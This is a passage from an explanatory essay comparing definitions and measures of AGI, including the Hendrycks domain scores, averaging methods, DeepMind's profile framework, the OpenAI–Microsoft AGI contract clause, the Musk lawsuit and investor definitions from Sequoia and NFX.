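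Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Their test covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other minds two each, and planning and adaptation one each.

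| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Name the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
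| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a person then judges whether the system can do each kind of task. They hope this approach will outlast ordinary benchmarks, since it has no fixed set of questions and answers for a developer to train a model on. The disadvantage, which they acknowledge, is that two careful graders can arrive at different totals.

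Both models score unevenly across abilities. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. One of the storage tasks, which could come up in Ledger's office, is to format a balance sheet according to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience.

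Developers can work around the missing memory. A model with a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can reread everything relevant before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one domain to cover for a weakness in another. They think this one is inefficient and breaks down when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They also count web search as a contortion, since it covers for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. The file of drone rules that Ledger's harness loads every morning is another example.

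These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd hasn't measured a later model, GPT-5.4, but he guesses that it would do better inside a good harness, especially on memory. He doubts that it would reach 100 percent on every dimension.

### The trouble with averages

Adam Khoja, another co-author of the definition, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which presents the total as a sign that AI is already halfway to AGI and that mostly ordinary research and engineering will cover the rest. This may be right, but it doesn't follow from GPT-5's score of 57. The missing 43 points include all ten for memory storage, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4, and nobody knows whether those ten will take as much work as the ten for mathematics did.

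The total also depends on how you combine the domains. Suppose a system scores 90 percent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The first result makes the system look nearly finished, and the second makes it look worthless. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it. They point out that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they advise reporting the whole profile.

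Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a way to avoid choosing a single average. The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean more than the other two. As *p* falls further, M(p) approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages M(p) over all *p* between −1 and 1.

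| Model | Arithmetic | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total in the current version of the definition. His geometric mean of 16 is also peculiar, because GPT-5 has a score of zero, which makes its true geometric mean 0. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8. His final figure of 24 depends much less on this choice.

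Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one should limit overall ability. Poor working memory, for instance, limits how well people reason. He also notes that a score of 24 is closer than a score of 58 to GPT-5's results on the second version of Chollet's puzzles, which were between about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over memory, hearing and arithmetic have no common unit.

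His average is less extreme than the geometric mean, which responds disproportionately to small changes near zero. If the system with nine scores of 90 improves from 0 to 1 percent in its worst domain, its arithmetic mean rises from 81 to 81.1, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 57. Someone grading by hand could easily be unsure whether to give a 0 or a 1. Human disabilities also pose a problem for any strict average. A blind lawyer might score zero for visual processing, and a measure that therefore puts her general intelligence at or near zero is flawed.

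The dispute doesn't matter at 100 percent, because any kind of average is perfect only if the system is perfect in every domain. The kind of average matters when people claim that a system is close to AGI or set the threshold slightly below 100 percent. Khoja, for example, makes his forecasts for a score of 95 or more, which a system could reach with full marks in nine domains and half marks for memory.

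### DeepMind's second framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), again with Morris and Legg as co-authors. The paper names a new set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

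The main difference from the Hendrycks definition is that Burnell and colleagues don't add the results into a total score. Testers give the system a broad set of private, independently checked tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. They publish the percentage of people the system beats in each of the ten faculties as a profile. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does in the others. Burnell and colleagues don't specify a profile that counts as AGI, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

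They also changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school or its equivalent. Against this group, the Spanish translation system from the earlier example would rise from the 40th percentile to around the 94th, even though its translations would be no better. Either group is a valid comparison, but a company that says its model beats most people should explain which people it means.

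Burnell and colleagues would measure processing speed, which is a tenth of the Hendrycks score, separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They count learning as a faculty and want systems to acquire and keep new knowledge over time, so Ledger's weakness would show clearly in its profile.

So far the scheme has no published results for any model. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

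### Tests designed for people

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists have spent a century checking this for people, but their evidence may not apply to machines. In one of the working-memory tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the system has to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. A person who does this well probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other tasks. The result is informative about a person because human abilities go together in this way, whereas a few lines of code can do the same task with a million numbers and do nothing else.

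Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychologists' tests might not be valid for computers and that researchers should check this before using them in a benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that people in AI argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on testing humans, which already had a definition of it.

An advantage of CHC theory is that nobody designed it to favor or disfavor an AI company. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point but separates the theory from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and decide who passes. Those choices can change a system's score. For example, McGrew lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had kept them as one ability and split its ten points equally between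 storage and retrieval, GPT-5 would have lost five points instead of ten for its zero in storage.

Even a general factor might mean something different in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that AI models' abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. If one model beats another on every test, the cause may be more computing power in training rather than anything like *g*.

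Tools also make test results harder to interpret. If a model looks up a historical date on the internet, the examiner has tested its ability to search and learned little about its memory. Removing the tools solves that problem, but the result then describes a system nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give the human volunteers the same tools. They admit that the model then seems to gain intelligence from its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

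The tests are still useful. A system that scores zero on remembering yesterday's conversation has an important limitation, whatever psychologists think of the category. High scores are harder to interpret, because a machine may have earned them in a way that wouldn't help it with anything else.

### Are people general?

All these schemes assume that matching people is enough for general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and three colleagues reject that assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

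Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He has adapted to chess as well as any human can, but an ordinary computer program still beats him easily. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. A system with finite resources therefore does better by concentrating on some tasks than by spreading itself over all of them.

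Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of LeCun's argument. According to The Decoder, he wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that "no free lunch" puts a practical constraint on any finite system. But as Goldfeder and colleagues summarise his view, a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. They answer that real people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

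Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people aren't universal, but people can still be general. The chess example concerns performance, and a generalist doesn't have to be the best at anything. Carlsen can also drive, cook and hold a conversation, none of which a chess engine can do. Fast Company (2025) reports the same objection from LeCun's critics, who say that people are clearly generalists next to a calculator. "General" is usually a comparative word and doesn't require the ability to do everything. The theorem is also weak evidence against human generality, because it treats every possible problem as equally important, including the endless ones with no pattern that anybody could learn. Legg and Hutter avoided this by giving more weight to simple environments.

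Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about human intelligence, but both were skeptical of the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said large language models would not get there.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and also do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, except that the system must end up better than people. Ledger would also fail to meet this definition.

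They say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own definition has a similar problem. Testers can time how fast a system learns a task, but to show that it can learn anything important, they have to decide what is important, and that list will grow too.

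## AGI as economically valuable work, and the contract that relied on it

More money has depended on the OpenAI definition that Goldfeder and colleagues rejected than on any other definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, OpenAI put almost the same words into a contract with Microsoft, and the two companies spent much of the next seven years renegotiating what should happen when such systems existed.

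OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and start helping. It was worried about a race that leaves no time for safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival is to AGI, which is hard without first settling what counts as AGI.

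### What the definition leaves open

An employer might prefer a system that does the accounts better than an accountant, equally well but faster, or slightly worse for a hundredth of the price. Only the first clearly outperforms the accountant. OpenAI also doesn't say which humans the system has to outperform. Outperforming the median bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one in the country, which is why Morris and colleagues used percentiles.

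The result also depends on how long the comparison lasts. Over one week, Ledger, the insurance system that doesn't retain what it learns from one day to the next, outperforms the staff it replaced. It might not over two years in which the company keeps inventing new kinds of insurance. The Charter definition doesn't mention learning, but a job that changes may require it. Whether Ledger counts as "highly autonomous" depends on how much it matters that people have to write its instructions.

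The Charter uses the plural "systems", so a large collection of specialised programs might qualify, with one for tax returns and another for X-rays, even though none of them would be general. The contract with Microsoft closed this loophole, perhaps by accident, by requiring a single system to meet the definition. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, an item on the technology site The Verge, reports that the 2019 agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

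"Economically valuable" could refer to what people pay for work or to what the work is worth to those who benefit from it. A father who looks after his own children earns nothing, although a nanny is paid for the same work. Wages are the easiest measure to collect, so most people who try to apply the definition count paid work.

OpenAI doesn't say whether physical work counts. Read literally, the definition includes it, since people pay for a great deal of cleaning, building and nursing. But many people read it more narrowly. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes the threshold as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This paraphrase makes AGI easier to reach by leaving out physical work and counting systems that only match humans.

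OpenAI has also defined AGI loosely. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described it as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, includes a chess engine. These definitions would classify some real machines differently.

### Forty percent of the workers, 71 percent of the wages

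The word "most" is ambiguous even if everyone agrees on the rest of the definition. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, and a new system outperforms the clerks and the engineers but can't do the third job, which requires lifting patients out of bed.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Total wages | Does the system outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million | No |
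| Clerks | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Engineers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Total | 100 | | $4.2 million | |

The system outperforms 40 of the 100 workers, so it fails if "most" refers to people. Those 40 earn $3 million of the $4.2 million in wages, or 71 percent, so it passes if "most" refers to wages. If you classify caring as physical work and exclude physical work, the carers drop out of the table and the system scores 100 percent. That choice is debatable, because a good carer also has to notice that a patient is confused and work out why.

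Counting tasks instead of jobs gives yet another answer. Suppose the system can do nine of each engineer's ten tasks, but a person still has to visit the building site. It covers 90 percent of the tasks but can't fully replace any of the engineers.

Wages are also an awkward measure because the system changes them. If anyone can buy the clerks' and engineers' work from a machine for a tenth of the old price, the same amount of work is worth $300,000 a year instead of $3 million. The carers still earn $1.2 million, so the system's share of all paid work falls from 71 percent to 20 percent, although it can do exactly what it did before. On this reading, the system was AGI when it was released and stopped being AGI once widespread use had lowered the price of its work. Customers might buy more of the work as it gets cheaper, which would reduce the fall in its value, or prevent it entirely if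 they bought ten times as much. But then whether a machine is AGI depends on how much more engineering people want when it is cheap, which isn't a property of the machine.

The obvious repair is to fix the list of jobs and their wages at some date, such as the year before the system's release. That works reasonably well over a few years but badly over long periods. In 1800 most people worked on farms. Modern driverless tractors, milking robots and looms could do most of the work of that time better than people did, but nobody thinks those machines are generally intelligent. When machines took over the old jobs, people learned other ones, and a fixed list of jobs doesn't measure that ability to learn.

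### The employment test and the million-dollar test

The idea of measuring AI by jobs is older than OpenAI. Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably.

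Nilsson's test is stricter than the Charter definition in some respects and more lenient in others. He counted jobs rather than wages, so the system in the example would be at 40 percent at most, and he didn't exempt carers. But a machine only had to do a job acceptably, which is the standard employers usually apply to people. He also saw the danger that engineers would pass the test by building a separate program for each job, and he argued instead for general systems that people could educate, as they educate new employees, to do any of thousands of jobs. So he was using work as a sign of the ability to learn, though the fraction of jobs a machine can do doesn't measure that ability by itself.

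In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads AI at Microsoft, suggested testing an AI system by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system would have to research what people want, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the contract and run the advertising, with little human help. He called a system that could pass "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI.

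This test needs no agreed list of tasks, and a bank statement records the result. It also covers abilities that exams miss, such as carrying on after a supplier fails to deliver. But a single success could be luck. Suppose 100 copies of a system each spend the whole $100,000 on one fashionable gadget, and each gadget has a one in ten chance of selling for $1 million and is otherwise worthless. About ten copies would pass, but the average across all 100 would be about $100,000, the amount each started with, so they would have shown no business sense. A better version would run the test many times and average the results.

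The test would still measure market conditions as well as the system's ability. If thousands of equally clever systems try to sell on the same platform, they will compete away each other's profits and most will fail. A system could also pass by committing fraud, or by being excellent at online retail even if it is useless at everything else. Many generally intelligent people would fail the test.

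### Two ways of measuring work

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how much paid work AI systems can do by giving them samples of it. The two best-known attempts were published a month apart and reached very different results.

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on work they had produced, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A model receives the instructions and any reference files and returns a finished document. Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's document with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether it is better, worse or about as good.

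The best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under 48 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71 percent for its own GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often the model outperforms the expert. The tasks are also samples that somebody selected, cleaned up and explained in writing, so a score of 83 percent doesn't mean that a model can do 83 percent of the work in those occupations.

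The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, appeared in October 2025. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including architectural drawings, animated videos, video games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers almost 29 hours on average, with a median of about 11 and a half, and cost an average of $632. The AI agent gets the client's brief and accompanying files. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

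The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found unfinished work, files that wouldn't open, and buildings that changed shape from one drawing to the next. These results are a year old, so they don't show what current systems can do, but the gap between 48 percent and 2.5 percent in the same autumn still needs an explanation.

Part of the difference is the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agent has to see or hear its own mistakes. Length also matters, because a GDPval task takes an expert around seven hours on average, and a project four times as long gives an agent many more chances to make an error that ruins everything after it. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of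 the time and can't repair its mistakes, it has about a 60 percent chance of finishing ten steps without an error, but only about a 13 percent chance of finishing forty.

Both tests sample some kinds of work fairly, but neither shows whether a system outperforms humans at *most* valuable work. They leave out all physical jobs, including those of the 60 carers. They also leave out meetings, clients who change their minds, and noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. A company that cites one of these scores as evidence of AGI is choosing to count only the part of the economy that the test covers.

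### How a definition became a contract term

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power but didn't want to become an ordinary product company. OpenAI said it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI itself. The following year Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2024), citing the company's own account, reported that the licence was supposed to expire once OpenAI achieved AGI.

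This arrangement made sense for an organisation controlled by a nonprofit. The founders didn't want one corporation to own AGI if it turned out to be as powerful as they expected. Microsoft was buying rights to the technology developed before AGI, and in 2019 excluding AGI may have seemed a minor concession, since few people thought it was close. The public announcement didn't define AGI. The contract's definition, which used the Charter's wording, became public only years later, as a trial exhibit.

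Nolan reports that before the autumn of 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. This was a weakness in the contract, because a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights, which gave OpenAI a reason to make one early. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do this, using one very capable model as the excuse. Because the condition was vague, the power to declare it met strengthened OpenAI's position even if OpenAI never used it.

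In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to make the condition more concrete. The Information, a subscription news site, reported this in December 2024 after seeing documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the central passage, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Neither company had disclosed this agreement. The Decoder's account of the same report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older condition about valuable work rather than a replacement for it.

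The profit threshold is absurd as a theory of intelligence. Saudi Aramco has made more than $100 billion in a single year by selling oil, and a company that gave AGI away free would never reach that amount. But the threshold is fairly sensible as a commercial term, because OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. It meant, roughly, that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors everything they were owed. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison also quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence and then saying "bye" to its investors with a cheque for their capped return.

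Even the $100 billion condition was less measurable than it looks, because it was about the *ability* to generate profits, and somebody would have had to forecast what a system could earn. OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI would have had an interest in a high forecast, and Microsoft in a low one.

### Experts who never met

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement was part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's approval. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, another article from The Verge, OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if the conversion had not gone through by New Year's Eve.

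The agreement also meant that Microsoft would lose less if the panel verified AGI, because it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But other important terms still depended on AGI. OpenAI would continue sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would last only until AGI.

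Both companies would have cared about the date of the panel's verdict. If OpenAI's payments came to $10 billion a year, for example, a verdict at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would save it $30 billion. The real sums are not public, and the companies had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, but the panel's decision could still have moved a lot of money.

The companies didn't publish who would sit on the panel or what standard it would use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out. An expert who agreed with Chollet and one who agreed with Nilsson could each apply their own definition correctly and vote differently on the same system. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, made it clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither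 a definition nor a timeline. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella had said in February that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for his company to claim an AGI milestone.

The Decoder is right that the secrecy deserved criticism, but the contract may have given the panel an undisclosed standard to apply. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon. That day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their own deal still stood. The statement, which Microsoft published, included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but neither company had released the definition.

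It lasted two more months, until the companies announced another agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the new terms without using the word "AGI".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
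| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |

The payments continue at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. This is an inference, since neither company explicitly announced the end of the clause, and the published summary doesn't mention the research methods. But the phrase has no other obvious purpose. Even if OpenAI built a system that met every published definition of AGI, it would still owe Microsoft the same share of its revenue until 2030 or until the payments reached the cap.

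### Why dates and a cap replaced AGI

The companies had several reasons to change the deal, and most had little to do with how to define AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, which it can now do, and Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. We therefore can't conclude that the clause collapsed because nobody could define AGI. But each revision did leave less to judgment. At first OpenAI could apply a vague phrase by itself. Later versions relied on a profit figure, which still required a forecast, and then on a panel of outsiders. Under the current terms, the companies can calculate what OpenAI owes from financial records and dates.

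Two parties with opposite interests need a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and the Charter definition doesn't provide one. In the example with the carers, OpenAI's lawyers would count wages and get 71 percent, Microsoft's would count workers and get 40 percent, and a judge would have no basis in the contract's definition for choosing between them.

A vague contract term can still be enforceable. Companies routinely promise "reasonable efforts", and courts enforce such promises because they have decided many similar cases and can ask what people in the trade normally do. For AGI, there are no earlier cases and no normal practice. The usual solution is to appoint an expert whom both sides trust, and the panel was meant to fill that role. It might have worked if the experts had received a precise standard and a list of tests in advance, but the parties would have had to agree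 on that standard while knowing which answer each of them wanted.

The Charter definition can still be useful outside a contract. A company can reasonably say, as a goal, that it wants to build machines that do most valuable work. Some forecasters also use economic definitions, and they can add their own date and threshold. OpenAI has relied on the term AGI less, at least in its formal statements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present concerns than the Charter did. The company's president, Greg Brockman, still used the term again for a product launch in September.

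### The court never decided about GPT-4

Elon Musk came close to making a judge define AGI. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that it had already built AGI. The complaint, as Siegler quotes it, calls GPT-4 "an A.G.I. algorithm" and therefore "expressly outside the scope" of Microsoft's exclusive licence. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, Musk wanted a judge to rule to that effect.

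He later dropped this suit and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf, 2024), published on the website HackerNoon, reproduces the relevant claim. Musk asked the court to declare the whole licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to declare that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next generation of models were AGI and that the licence didn't cover them. OpenAI and Microsoft denied both points. OpenAI therefore maintained that it had *not* built AGI, although a finding that it had could have released it from obligations to Microsoft. In 2024 it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and it had little to gain from being released in this way.

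Musk's argument was weak under the contract's definition of AGI, which required a highly autonomous system that outperformed people at most valuable work. GPT-4 couldn't do an ordinary office job without somebody checking nearly everything it did. Even Morris and colleagues had rated ChatGPT only as Emerging AGI. Musk relied partly on a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, including human-level reasoning. That might matter if the contract had defined AGI by the ability to reason.

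No judge ever had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), refused to block OpenAI's business plans while the case was running. Musk and his fellow plaintiffs had 26 claims, and the court offered to hear the core ones quickly and put the others on hold. It accepted OpenAI's proposal about which claims to take first. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), from 1 May, the court went through those claims one by one, dealing with broken promises, fraud and charitable trusts, but not with whether GPT-4 was AGI.

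Only two claims reached the jury in the spring of 2026: that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves (Fortune, 2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and barred both sides from detailing the risks of AGI. The term "AGI" kept coming up because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the jurors didn't need to know what it meant.

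On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury took less than two hours, and as TechRadar's *Elon Musk's legal war with OpenAI ends in utter defeat* explains, it never considered whether his claims were true. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. Fortune (2026) adds that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

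## The investors' definition: an AI that can figure things out

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *2026: This is AGI*, which defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They were writing for startup founders, and told them that AGI had already arrived. Their definition is too vague for a judge to use in a contract dispute.

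### Knowledge, reasoning and iteration

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang recall asking some leading researchers to define AGI. The researchers replied that they each had their own definition but would know AGI when they saw it. Grady and Huang say that as investors they lack the "moral authority" to propose a technical definition, so they offer a functional one. They care more about whether a job gets done than how.

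Sequoia argues that a person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it, and keeps trying until they find an answer, and that an AI needs to do the same. Its knowledge comes from pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. This made the original ChatGPT possible in 2022. Its reasoning comes from extra computing time before it answers, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in late 2024. Iteration came around the end of 2025, when Claude Code and other coding agents became good enough to work for hours, fix their own mistakes and decide what to do next. Sequoia calls such systems long-horizon agents, because they pursue a goal through many steps without instructions for each one. It concludes that they are "functionally AGI" because they have all three abilities.

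The essay's main example is a founder who tells his agent to find someone to run relations with software developers, technical enough to impress senior engineers and happy to be on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn and finds hundreds of people with the right job title. Because titles don't show who is good, it then looks for conference talks on YouTube, keeps the speakers whose talks drew a strong response, and narrows these to about a dozen with lively Twitter accounts. Three of them have been posting less, which the agent checks for because it sometimes means people are tired of their job. One has just changed jobs, and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works at a company that recently laid off marketing staff, and the agent drafts her a friendly email. The whole search takes 31 minutes.

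An employer could reasonably be impressed that the agent searched as a good recruiter would, without a procedure from the founder, and dropped a method that wasn't working. But the example ends with the draft, so it doesn't show that the agent can get a good recruiter's results. The essay doesn't report whether the woman replied or would have been good at the job, and she might have been posting less because she had a new baby.

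Sequoia also doesn't show that knowledge, reasoning and persistence are enough for AGI. A bright twelve-year-old has all three and still can't audit a bank. The ability to figure things out also varies in degree. A crow can figure out how to open a bin, and no human can figure out everything, but Sequoia doesn't say how many things an AGI must figure out, how hard they should be, or how often it may fail.

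Ledger, the insurance system that doesn't retain what it learns from one day to the next, would probably meet Sequoia's definition. Sequoia treats notes passed between sessions as an ordinary part of a good harness, so Ledger's file of drone rules wouldn't count against it.

### When people stop checking

Another investment firm, NFX, also says AGI is here in practice, but unlike Sequoia, it looks at how people use AI instead of what the AI can do. In *Functional AGI is Already Here*, NFX partner Pete Flint writes that AGI arrives "when people stop auditing the intelligence and start relying on it". At that point, they turn to an AI first, as they would open Google Maps instead of asking for directions.

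Google Maps and pocket calculators are awkward comparisons for Flint, because people rely on them without checking and nobody calls them AGI. He could reply that he means general reliance, since he says AI has become the default for most people, on most tasks, most days. That would exclude both, but it's a large claim about how people behave, and he gives no figures for it.

How much people rely on a system can also be a poor guide to how competent it is. Suppose an assistant answers questions about tax, health and home repairs in a calm, friendly tone, and a quarter of its answers are wrong. Most of the damage takes years to show, so people stop checking the answers, and by Flint's criterion the assistant is AGI. If a newspaper then tests it and prints the results, people start checking again and it is no longer AGI, although nobody has changed its code. A hospital system that never made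 a mistake would not qualify either, if the law required a doctor to check every diagnosis.

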